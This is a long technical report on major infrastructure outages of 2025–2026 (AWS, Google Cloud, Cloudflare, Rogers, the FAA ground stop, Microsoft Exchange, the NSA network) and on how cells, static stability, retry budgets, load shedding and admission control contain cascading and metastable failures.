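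The planned release went wrong in its last two days. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and that another company, Chainguard, released software containing the fix before the agreed time. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, so attackers may already have known about them. Operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed, partly because of poor dependency mapping.

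Governments and companies in Europe and the United States took hundreds of websites offline while they updated them. This was disruptive, but it gave them time to patch without leaving the sites exposed. The patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later, and researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive one. On 19 November the developers released patches for seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of the problems was an incomplete fix from October, so operators who had hurried to patch then had to patch again.

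Two days earlier, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had told organisations to patch a serious flaw in Java immediately. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* that a researcher at Calif found the flaw with AI in an hour and built a working attack in two more hours, for less than $200 in AI usage. The attack did not work everywhere without changes, and Calif held back versions aimed at particular products.

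Finding a flaw has therefore become much faster than fixing it safely. AI helps PHP's security team sort reports, but people still work on every patch. Since July, the team has also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites former security officials who warn that pressure to patch quickly can increase downtime.

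### The National Security Agency's outage

On 17 November the internal network that staff at the US National Security Agency use for classified messages began to fail. The agency closed its headquarters to most employees that evening, and the disruption lasted three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed the PHP alert, which he said had "caused some of these systems to not come back up".

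Anonymous sources confirmed Clayton's account to CBS News (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*) and to Matishak (2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance and has not said whether it first tried the change on a small group of machines. Matishak's source said that logins put the heaviest load on the network, so managers staggered employees' arrival times while the network recovered. Sources also said that intelligence work continued.

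PHP's October patches were 27 days old by then, and the maintenance was scheduled. The outage is therefore reasonable evidence that patching can bring down an important system, but weaker evidence that rushing caused the failure.

### The other November outages

The NSA's outage came at the end of a week in which Microsoft's email had failed worldwide and flights had been halted across the United States. The table lists the other causes that organisations or officials reported, as collected by Grantham-Philips and colleagues and by Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*.

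| Date | Organisation | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments, including some from other banks' customers | Software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' applications down for 30 minutes, with fewer than 150 flights affected | Unspecified technology problem |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare disrupted | Internal update |
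| 17 November | Marriott | Customers unable to sign in | Unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | NSA | Classified internal network disrupted for three days | PHP patching, according to Clayton |

Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes", and the companies also denied any link or cyberattack. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer found the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge that conclusion.

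Outages that occur close together are weaker evidence of a link than they appear, because unrelated failures can cluster by chance, even in a month with fewer major outages than usual. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports nearly 6 million American complaints to the outage-tracking site Downdetector in the week to 16 November. That week had more complaints and more outages than any other in the past year, but there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical.

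Clayton also suggested a looser connection, that organisations were patching on a much larger scale than before. This is plausible, and AI may well have contributed by finding so many flaws. But the NSA's outage is the only one in the table that anyone has tied to a particular security patch. Apple's update could have been for any purpose, and JPMorgan has not explained where its bug came from. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems that write and change code might be contributing to the outages, but Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own, and nobody has produced evidence that AI contributed to the others.

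To establish a link, investigators would need to find the same patch, component or supplier behind at least two of the outages. The companies' brief statements don't give enough detail to check. JPMorgan, Apple, United and Marriott did not comment further when the Associated Press asked.

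## Containing outages in cloud and communications networks

Staged releases limit how many machines receive a faulty change. Cloud and telecoms companies also divide their systems into separate parts, so that a fault in one part leaves the others working. How well this protects customers depends mostly on what the parts still share.

A program usually knows the name of the service it needs to reach and looks up the numerical address in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS). Computers keep a copy of each answer for a set time, so an error and its correction both take a while to spread. The internet's separate networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to deliver data to an address. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass the announcement on, and every router picks the route it will use. If a DNS record is empty or a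 BGP announcement disappears, people can't reach a service even though its servers are working.

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, often hundreds of miles apart, and divide each region into zones. Each zone has its own power and cooling but is close enough to its neighbours to exchange data almost instantly. Zones are meant to contain a fire or a power cut. For example, when a data centre in one of Google's London zones lost outside power on 20 October 2026, Google Cloud (2026) reported that workloads in that zone became unavailable and then failed over. Regions are meant to contain larger disasters and faults in the control plane that a region's zones share.

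### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest cloud provider. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers in its Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database that Amazon sells and also uses in many of its own services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that updates DynamoDB's DNS records.

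DynamoDB spreads its traffic over many load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Each copy runs in a different zone, so updates continue if one zone fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

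Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that one Enactor starts on plan 100 and runs into long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner reaches plan 140, and a second Enactor applies that plan everywhere and begins deleting plans that are far out of date. The first Enactor then reaches DynamoDB's main record and writes plan 100 over plan 140, because it made its check long ago. The second Enactor deletes plan 100 as obsolete. Because that plan is now in use, the record loses all its addresses. In the actual outage, the deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying later plans, and engineers had to repair the system by hand.

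This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes act in an unlucky order. It could not have happened with a single Enactor. Amazon had added the extra copies for reliability, so the case supports Perrow's warning that backups can fail in ways of their own.

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What failed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | Connections to DynamoDB | Engineers found the fault at 12:38 and restored the records by 2:25. Outdated copies expired by 2:40 |
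| 2:25 am to 5:28 am | The system that manages physical servers | Engineers limited incoming work and restarted machines from 4:14 |
| 6:21 am to 10:36 am | Network settings for new virtual servers | Engineers reduced the load until the backlog cleared |
| 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Some load balancers | Engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36, which cleared the errors, and restored it at 2:09 |
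| 11:23 am to 1:50 pm | Launches still subject to limits | Engineers lifted the limits gradually |

The second phase began in EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers. Its management system holds a lease on each physical server and checks on that server every few minutes. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases began to expire while the database was unreachable, and EC2 could not launch virtual servers on a physical server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases across the region that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. This kept the system overloaded even though DynamoDB was working again. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this.

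By 5:28 am EC2 could launch virtual servers again, but the system that sends each one its network settings also had a backlog. Health checks on the load balancers tested new servers before their settings had arrived and marked working equipment as failed. Many results alternated between failed and healthy. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered automatic failover that took more working capacity out of service.

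Engineers restored DynamoDB in under three hours, but disruption in the region continued for almost twelve more hours. An estimate of the outage's length based only on how quickly Amazon could find and fix the original fault would have been about a fifth of the actual length.

### Which boundaries held

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Zones did not protect against the empty record, because Amazon makes one DNS plan for the whole region to simplify capacity management.

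Amazon later switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, so other regions had presumably been running with the same flaw. But each region had its own records, so an unlucky sequence of events in Virginia could not empty a record in Ireland.

The outage still affected some customers in other regions. Some could not sign in to Amazon's management console for those regions. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one common type of login could not query Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service. Redshift was looking up their user groups through a service in Virginia, and AWS describes this dependence as a defect. A switch-off test that blocked access to Virginia could have revealed it before the outage.

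Amazon's support centre moved to another region as designed, but still locked out legitimate customers. It relies on a separate system for account data and was designed to skip that system if a request failed. The lockout occurred because the system returned invalid data instead. Failover plans should therefore cover invalid data as well as failed requests.

### One configuration for every region

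On 12 June 2025, regional boundaries failed to contain a single faulty policy at Google. Google Cloud checks requests from customers' programs against policies on permissions and quotas, which limit how much each customer can use. Google had released new code for these checks region by region. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, so the staged rollout never tested it, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes. At about 10:45 am Pacific time, a new policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. The new code could not handle the blank fields and crashed repeatedly in every region.

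BTW Media's *One policy every region* cites Google's report as stating that the primary failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure, such as servers already running. Many customers were still affected. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud outage analysis June 12 2025* describes services that could not prove their identity to one another, so a working program could lose access to its data. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* reports that Google then bypassed the quota check and most regions recovered within two hours. The Iowa region took much longer because its policy database became overloaded.

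Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. At 11:05 UTC its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a routine query to return duplicate rows. These rows went into a file listing the features, or traits, that a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare's traffic-handling software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When the file exceeded the limit, the software crashed. Cloudflare (2025) says the file doubled in size, although the number of features would have had to more than triple to exceed 200.

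Cloudflare was introducing the permissions gradually too, and this made the fault harder to diagnose. The company rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent each version to its entire network. A version could be good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query, so websites failed, recovered and failed again. This pattern made engineers suspect an attack. By coincidence, the company's status page, which it hosts elsewhere, went down at the same time. Engineers restored an older file at 14:30, three hours after the first errors, and all services were back to normal at 17:06.

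Both companies rolled out the original change in stages, but its effects spread everywhere at once. CrowdStrike had made much the same mistake with its pattern files in 2024. To judge how far a bad change could spread, an assessor should look for the fastest route that anything, including data nobody regards as a release, takes to every machine.

Software can also handle a bad file more safely by rejecting it and continuing to use the last good one. Cloudflare would probably have avoided most of the damage if both versions of its software had done this. The older version, which some customers still used, did not crash but gave every visitor the score of a likely bot, so customers who blocked bots also blocked people. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from customers. ThousandEyes' *Internet report Cloudflare outage November 18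 2025* notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025. It was much shorter but also began with a setting that reached the whole network within seconds.

### Route leaks and route filters

BGP was designed for networks whose operators trust each other, and on its own it doesn't check whether a route announcement is correct. In a route leak, a network passes on routes it should not have shared, and traffic from other networks follows them.

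On 24 June 2019 a small internet provider in Pennsylvania, DQE, was using software that split blocks of addresses into smaller ones to steer its own traffic. DQE passed the resulting routes to a customer, the metals company Allegheny Technologies, which also had a connection to Verizon. Allegheny passed the routes on, and Verizon accepted them and announced them to the rest of the internet. Routers use the route for the smallest block that contains an address, so they chose these routes over the genuine ones. Traffic for Amazon, Cloudflare and many others went to two small networks that could not carry it. At the worst point, Cloudflare lost about 15 per cent of its traffic worldwide.

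Verizon could have stopped the leak with a filter that accepted only Allegheny's own addresses, or with a limit on the number of routes it would take from one customer. A newer defence uses signed records that specify which network may announce a block of addresses and how small the announced parts of it may be. Routers that checked these records would have rejected the split blocks wherever the owners had published suitable limits. Filters on customer connections are still necessary because checking the records would not catch a leak that repeated a genuine announcement unchanged, with the correct owner and block size.

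Missing filters can also bring down a network from inside. In July 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network when staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The routers received more than they could process and crashed. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecoms regulator, more than 12 million customers lost service, including Interac, which handles electronic payments. The outage began at 4:58 am on 8 July and lasted about 26 hours.

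The 2022 Rogers outage was so widespread because mobile and fixed-line services shared one core, according to iPhone in Canada's *CRTC Report Explains the ‘Catastrophic’ Rogers Outage from 2022* (2024). A customer with Rogers mobile and home connections therefore depended on a single point of failure for both. Rogers staff also depended on the failed network to manage their equipment and talk to each other. Rogers's radio masts kept transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to a competitor for emergency calls. For those calls, it would have been safer if the masts had failed too.

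Suitable settings on the core routers could have prevented the Rogers outage, according to BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage says company made necessary changes*. A router that limits the number of routes it accepts can refuse the excess and keep running. In *Telecom* (2024), a letter to Rogers, the regulator CRTC accepts that the company's later measures addressed the cause. Rogers also announced that it would separate its mobile and fixed-line cores, which should limit the damage from mistakes that filters do not catch.

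Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk assessment method lowered the rating after earlier phases succeeded, and by the sixth phase the rating was low. This method is unsafe when each phase changes something different. Five successful phases gave Rogers little information about what would happen when it removed the filter.

### The American ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 pm to 8:15 pm Eastern time. A flood of data had disrupted radar and radio links at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) describes the flood as about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, had been installing a router at a radio site in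 El Dorado, Arkansas. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked that site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas.

Much of the FAA's equipment uses older telephone technology and could not handle 200 to 250 attempts a second, a rate an ordinary web server could manage. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that officials found no sign of a cyberattack or of a link to that week's Microsoft outage.

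The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a more detailed explanation on 1 December. Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026) reports that technicians first tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. On 13 November a technician again could not configure it properly and forced the installation through, unaware of a fault in the main fibre-optic line. This flooded a backup copper line with messages, which spread across the network. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes this as the preliminary root cause.

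L3Harris (2026) blames the outage on an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and has asked a manufacturer for new software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made the new device, replies that the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it and that the software request did not concern HPE (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). The Transportation Department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026). Each company has a financial interest in its own version, so the inspector general's findings should carry more weight.

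The technical accounts are easier to reconcile than the arguments over blame. Bedford also described a design flaw that nobody noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time", which is close to Perrow's definition of a normal accident. But the first installation had failed three weeks earlier, and nobody had found the faulty line when the technician returned. An unforeseen combination and a neglected warning both seem to have contributed, as at Three Mile Island.

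Burke reports that 68 similar devices had been installed without trouble, but 68 installations are too few to rule out a rare problem. If one installation in 1,000 caused a flood, there would still be a 93 per cent chance of seeing none in 68. At that rate, the FAA should expect about two floods while replacing its roughly 2,000 old routers.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all of them landed safely. Some radio and radar links kept working, and controllers could stop new flights from adding to their work. This fits Leveson and colleagues' argument that designers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled, though the network beneath it turned out not to be. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

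Isolating the two sites worked, but someone had to find them first. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy criticised L3Harris for taking too long. The FAA has since turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the flood began and on about 60 similar ones. Automatically limiting how many connection attempts any one site can send would probably have contained the flood much sooner, and would also cover floods with other causes.

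### Cells, regional control planes and static stability

A fault confined to one region may still affect thousands of companies, so many cloud services divide a region into cells. Each cell is a complete copy of the service, with its own servers and data, for a fixed group of customers. If there are 20 equal cells, a fault confined to one affects 5 per cent of customers. The company grows by adding cells and limits the size of each, so engineers can test a cell at full size, including its recovery. Amazon's lease system failed because it could not renew all its leases before they timed out, and a full-size recovery test might have revealed that limit. Amazon is now building such tests.

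If one customer's requests crash any server that handles them, that customer will bring down every server in the cell. Shuffle sharding reduces the harm to others by giving customers different, overlapping sets of servers. Suppose there are eight servers and each customer uses two. If the servers are divided into four fixed pairs, the bad requests cut off a quarter of all customers. If customers are instead spread evenly over all 28 possible pairs, only 1 in 28 loses both servers. Another 12 in 28 lose one server and can continue on the other if it can handle the extra load.

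Cells don't help if they all receive the same bad configuration at once, as every region did at Google. Configuration changes have to roll out one cell at a time, with a pause between cells. The system that directs customers to their cells is also shared, so its designers should keep it simple and change it rarely.

A regional control plane removes a dependency on other regions, but some functions, such as enforcing a worldwide quota, are hard to divide. A provider could give each of three regions a third of a customer's quota to enforce alone, and adjust the shares slowly. A customer with most of its traffic in one region might then reach the limit there while its quota in other regions went unused. That may be worth accepting, because a fast global update can turn one mistake into a global outage.

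Static stability means that a system can keep working through a failure without changing anything. Suppose a company needs 12 servers and runs them across three zones. If it runs four in each zone, losing one zone leaves eight, and the company has to launch four more. If it runs six in each zone, it still has the 12 it needs after losing one. In general, a service spread evenly over n zones needs n/(n − 1) times its normal capacity to survive the loss of one zone in this way.

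| Zones | Capacity to pay for | Share of the total load each zone must be able to carry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200% | 50% each with both working, 100% after losing one |
| 3 | 150% | 33% each with all working, 50% after losing one |
| 4 | 133% | 25% each with all working, 33% after losing one |

Launching replacement servers after a failure costs less than keeping spares running, but it depends on the control plane when many other customers are also trying to launch servers. During Amazon's outage, new launches in Virginia did not return to normal until 10:36 am, almost eleven hours after it began. Companies that already had enough servers running could wait for launches to recover, provided their software did not need DynamoDB.

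When the login credentials of some machines in Amazon's Redshift service expired, automatic software tried to replace the machines, but EC2 could not supply new ones. The last of the affected groups of machines stayed unavailable until 4:05 am on 21 October, more than a day after engineers had repaired DynamoDB. A longer grace period for credentials would have given Redshift more time, but it would also have let anyone who had stolen them use them for longer.

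## Preventing overload that outlasts its cause

During Amazon's October 2025 outage, part of the system stayed overloaded after engineers had repaired the original fault. An overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone is called a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) sets out the framework that most later work uses, which is based on failures at Facebook.

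In this framework, a system can be stable, vulnerable or failed. A stable system carries little enough load to recover by itself from a temporary overload. A vulnerable system handles its normal load, but a temporary overload can push it into the failed state, where it stays overloaded and does almost no useful work. This requires both a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or the loss of some servers, and a sustaining loop, in which overload creates more work or reduces capacity, making the overload worse.

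Operators run systems in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90 per cent of requests, so the company can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database. They time out, so no answers come back to refill the cache, and the database stays overloaded even though the cache is working again. To avoid this risk entirely, the company would need a database with ten times the capacity.

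Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, welcomed the framework but thought it less novel than its authors suggested, because people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

### The arithmetic of a retry storm

The loop that most commonly sustains an overload is a retry storm, a surge of repeated requests from clients whose earlier requests failed. Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A client that gets no answer within a second abandons the request and sends it again, making up to four attempts in all. The service receives no notice that the client has stopped waiting, so it still processes the abandoned request when its turn comes.

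Now half the servers lose power for a few minutes. Capacity falls to 500, the queue grows, and soon every request waits longer than a second. Each request is now sent four times, so the load rises to 2,800 a second. When the power returns, the service can again process 1,000 requests a second, enough for the 700 that users want. But it is still receiving 2,800, and it spends all its time on requests that have already timed out. Nobody gets an answer, so the retries continue. User demand has to fall below 1,000/4 = 250 requests a second, about a third of normal, before the load drops below capacity.

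Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. A system cannot have a metastable failure if its normal load is below

C / (w_L × w_C)

where C is its normal capacity, w_L is the most that the loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the most that it can divide the capacity. Here w_L is 4 and w_C is 1. If overload also made the servers work at half speed, w_C would be 2 and the limit would fall to 125.

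Retries multiply when requests pass through several layers. Suppose a phone app calls a web server, which calls an account service, which calls a database. If the app, the web server and the account service each make up to four attempts, one tap on the phone can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database queries. The table compares retry policies for a service with a capacity of 1,000 and a normal demand of 700.

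| Retry policy | Highest load, in requests a second | Demand at which recovery is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Four attempts at each of three layers | 44,800 | Below 16 |
| Four attempts at one layer | 2,800 | Below 250 |
| Two attempts at one layer | 1,400 | Below 500 |
| Retries limited to 10 per cent of requests | 770 | Below 909 |
| No retries | 700 | Below 1,000 |

Only the last two policies keep the service in the stable state at its normal demand.

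A short trigger may do no harm, because retries take time to build up. In this example, repairing the original fault is enough as long as the load has not grown beyond 1.43 times normal (1,000/700). Above that, engineers may also have to cut the load, and they often lose time because their first instinct is to fix the trigger and wait.

### Metastable failures on record

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 failures that appeared to be metastable, and added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations and included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade.

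For the 18 cases with a recorded duration, the median was between five and six hours. The longest, at IBM in June 2021, lasted just over three days. The shortest lasted about ten minutes and involved a database cluster running at only 10 to 30 per cent of capacity, which recovered by itself once the trigger had gone. By the framework's definition, that cluster was in the stable state and its failure wasn't metastable, but it shows how spare capacity can help a system recover.

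In a survey of companies' published outage reports, about 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and about 35 per cent of incidents involved a spike in load. Nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers had to shed load to recover from more than half. Companies mostly publish reports on serious outages, and some reports lacked enough detail to confirm that a feedback loop had sustained the failure. The survey therefore gives a good picture of how such failures work, but not of how often they happen.

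The loop at Twitter involved garbage collection, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, and did not depend on retries. Engineers were testing a core service at peak load on a busy day when requests queued up and filled the memory. The software then spent more time on garbage collection, which slowed the work and lengthened the queue. The success rate stopped falling only after the engineers shed enough load, and it stayed below target until they restarted the service. An assessor who checks only retry settings would miss a loop like this.

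### Microsoft's email outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed around the world for most of a day. Users reach it through gateway servers, which pass connections on to many Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft has two separate gateway systems, but Exchange Online can use only one because of its size.

The cause was a defect in a Windows update that Microsoft had made specially for these gateways and installed in July. The defect led to lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, and under heavy load so many tasks waited for the same lock that the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines, which have more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores and missed it, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July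 bug* (Constantin, 2026).

Microsoft had released the update in stages over several weeks, and it then ran for more than three months without trouble. It needed an unusually heavy load to fail, and three things provided one:

- About 15 hours before the collapse, the chat and meeting service Teams automatically moved its traffic from the other gateway system to the one that Exchange Online uses.
- Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's server capacity was out of service, which raised the load on each remaining server by about 16 per cent.
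- Traffic in the United States was at its daily peak.

Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, but the final *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. The final report also says the gateway could normally have handled all three conditions at once. The July defect had made a stable system vulnerable without anyone noticing.

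Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which quotes the preliminary report, describes isolated server failures in some regions after Teams moved. As servers locked up, software automatically redirected their users to healthy servers, as in the ten-server example. The extra load made lock contention more likely on those servers too. In under two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure within one region, but they did not contain this one, which the preliminary report attributed to "a separate issue".

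Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) tracks the failure's spread from outside Microsoft, using traffic data from many broadband providers. Connections through Santiago and Chicago collapsed first, and most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes. Half of the 32 locations that failed had lost more than half their normal traffic within 14 minutes. After an hour, total Exchange traffic was down 84 per cent.

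Connection attempts then rose to as much as 68 per cent above the expected level as phones and computers kept retrying, while responses fell to about 73 per cent below it. The 68 per cent rise is not directly comparable with the fourfold rise in the worked example, because one connection can carry many requests.

Microsoft dates the first impact to 16:20 UTC, when its engineers received an alert, but the wider collapse began at about 17:35. Refusing some traffic during that gap of over an hour might have kept the rest flowing. The table combines Infoblox's measurements with times from Microsoft's reports, as relayed by Information Age, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

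| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | First impact, according to Microsoft |
| 17:35 | Exchange traffic begins to collapse worldwide |
| 19:20 | Engineers have worked out that missing servers, not extra demand, are causing the overload |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other changes have not worked |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin installing a fix |
| 11:20 | First wave of recovery in the outside measurements |
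| 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
| 16:10 | Impact ends, according to Microsoft |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes by Microsoft's times, but it was shorter for many users. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, put it at nearly 18 hours for his own organisation, about the same as in Infoblox's data.

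Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it restarted. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change didn't help because the faulty change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code. They installed it on large groups of servers, often more than half of a region's servers together, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Large groups were probably necessary because a few servers on their own would have faced all the waiting traffic.

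Infoblox calls this a metastable failure, which is only partly right. The servers still could not recover in the early hours of 13 November, after the American peak had passed, so the overload had outlasted one of its triggers. But the defect remained until engineers installed the fix, and nobody knows how quickly the gateway would have recovered without it.

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to other gateways and kept near-normal traffic, although features that relied on Exchange Online failed. Microsoft let incoming email wait longer and says it found no business messages permanently lost. Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). The outage also delayed the automatic removal of malicious emails after delivery, and some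 users could skip the usual safety check when they clicked on a link.

Microsoft blamed its email outage of November 25, 2024 on a change that caused "an influx of retry requests", according to ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Outage Analysis November 25, 2024* (2024). *Microsoft Restores 365 Services After Hours of Disruption* (Hill, 2026) reports that high load coincided with reduced capacity during maintenance in January 2026.

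### Controls that break the loop

Some controls belong in the client, which can limit retries, and others in the server, which can reject requests. A large service usually needs both because its operator can't change every client. An email provider, for example, can't rewrite the mail program on every phone.

With backoff, a client waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Adding a random delay stops clients that failed together from returning together. Suppose 60,000 clients lose their connections to the service in the worked example and all try again exactly 30 seconds later. The service has room for only 300 extra requests a second, so the delays would have to spread the clients over at least 200 seconds. Some users would then wait longer than necessary after a brief fault. Backoff also only postpones retries. In a long outage, new users keep arriving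 and each still makes four attempts, so the load eventually reaches 2,800 requests a second.

A retry budget limits the number of retries directly. If a client program may retry no more than 10 per cent of its requests, the load cannot exceed 770. If three layers each have this budget, the load grows by a factor of at most 1.1³, or 1.33, instead of 64. But when a brief fault affects 30 per cent of requests, only a third of the failed requests get a second attempt. The other users see an error that a retry might have prevented.

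A circuit breaker stops a client from calling a service that keeps failing. Once the share of requests that fail passes a set level, the client reports an error immediately and sends only an occasional test request until the service recovers. This gives the service time to clear its queue. A breaker can also cut off parts that still work. If one of a database's ten sections fails completely, a breaker that counts all failures together and trips at 10 per cent will block the other nine. Breakers that all reset at the same moment can cause a new overload, so each should let traffic back gradually.

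Load shedding on the server can end a retry storm even if the clients don't change. Suppose the service in the worked example immediately refused every request that it could not finish within a second. It would then complete up to 1,000 useful requests a second, more than the 700 that users want, and the storm would die out. This works only if refusing a request takes little work. If it took 36 per cent as much work as serving the request, 2,800 refusals a second would use up the whole capacity. The server should therefore refuse requests before it checks a password or queries a database. Someone also has to decide in advance which requests to refuse. An email company might refuse searches so that it can keep delivering messages.

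Admission control limits the work in progress and accepts a new request only when there is room. If a server handles 1,000 requests a second and clients time out after one second, a request behind more than 1,000 others will time out before the server reaches it. A limit of 500 keeps the wait to half a second, but it turns away short bursts that a longer queue could have absorbed.

The limit has to match the system's real capacity, which can change with every update. Microsoft's July defect reduced what its newer servers could handle under load, so a limit based on the company's laboratory tests might well have been too high to help.

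Admission control also helps during recovery, when operators can readmit users in steps. After an earlier Microsoft outage in October 2025, engineers restored traffic gradually to avoid overloading services that were still recovering, according to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025). Users readmitted last wait longer, even though some servers are already working.

### Testing for the vulnerable state

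A system with a good uptime record can still be in the vulnerable state, so an assessor can start with Huang and colleagues' formula. The formula requires the capacity of the actual production machines and the maximum number of attempts at every layer, including apps the operator does not control. The system may be vulnerable if its normal peak load exceeds the result. If any layer retries without a limit, no load is certain to be safe.

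The next step is to overload the system deliberately, remove the cause and see whether it recovers without help. An ordinary load test doesn't show this because it only raises traffic to the expected peak. Engineers could remove half the capacity for ten seconds, then a minute, then five minutes, and record the longest interruption the service recovers from by itself. They should also combine conditions that often occur together, such as peak traffic, maintenance and failover from another service. Microsoft's defect occurred only under that kind of combination, on the newest hardware.

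Such a test can cause the failure it is meant to detect, as happened at Twitter. It is safer to start with one cell at a quiet hour, with load shedding ready, and send it enough artificial traffic to match a busy day.

Models can cover combinations of conditions that are too dangerous to test. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines formulas from queueing theory, simulators and programs that imitate a service, so that engineers can predict when the service becomes vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simpler model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. However, a model can reveal only the feedback loops that its rules allow for. Bronson and colleagues described protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem.

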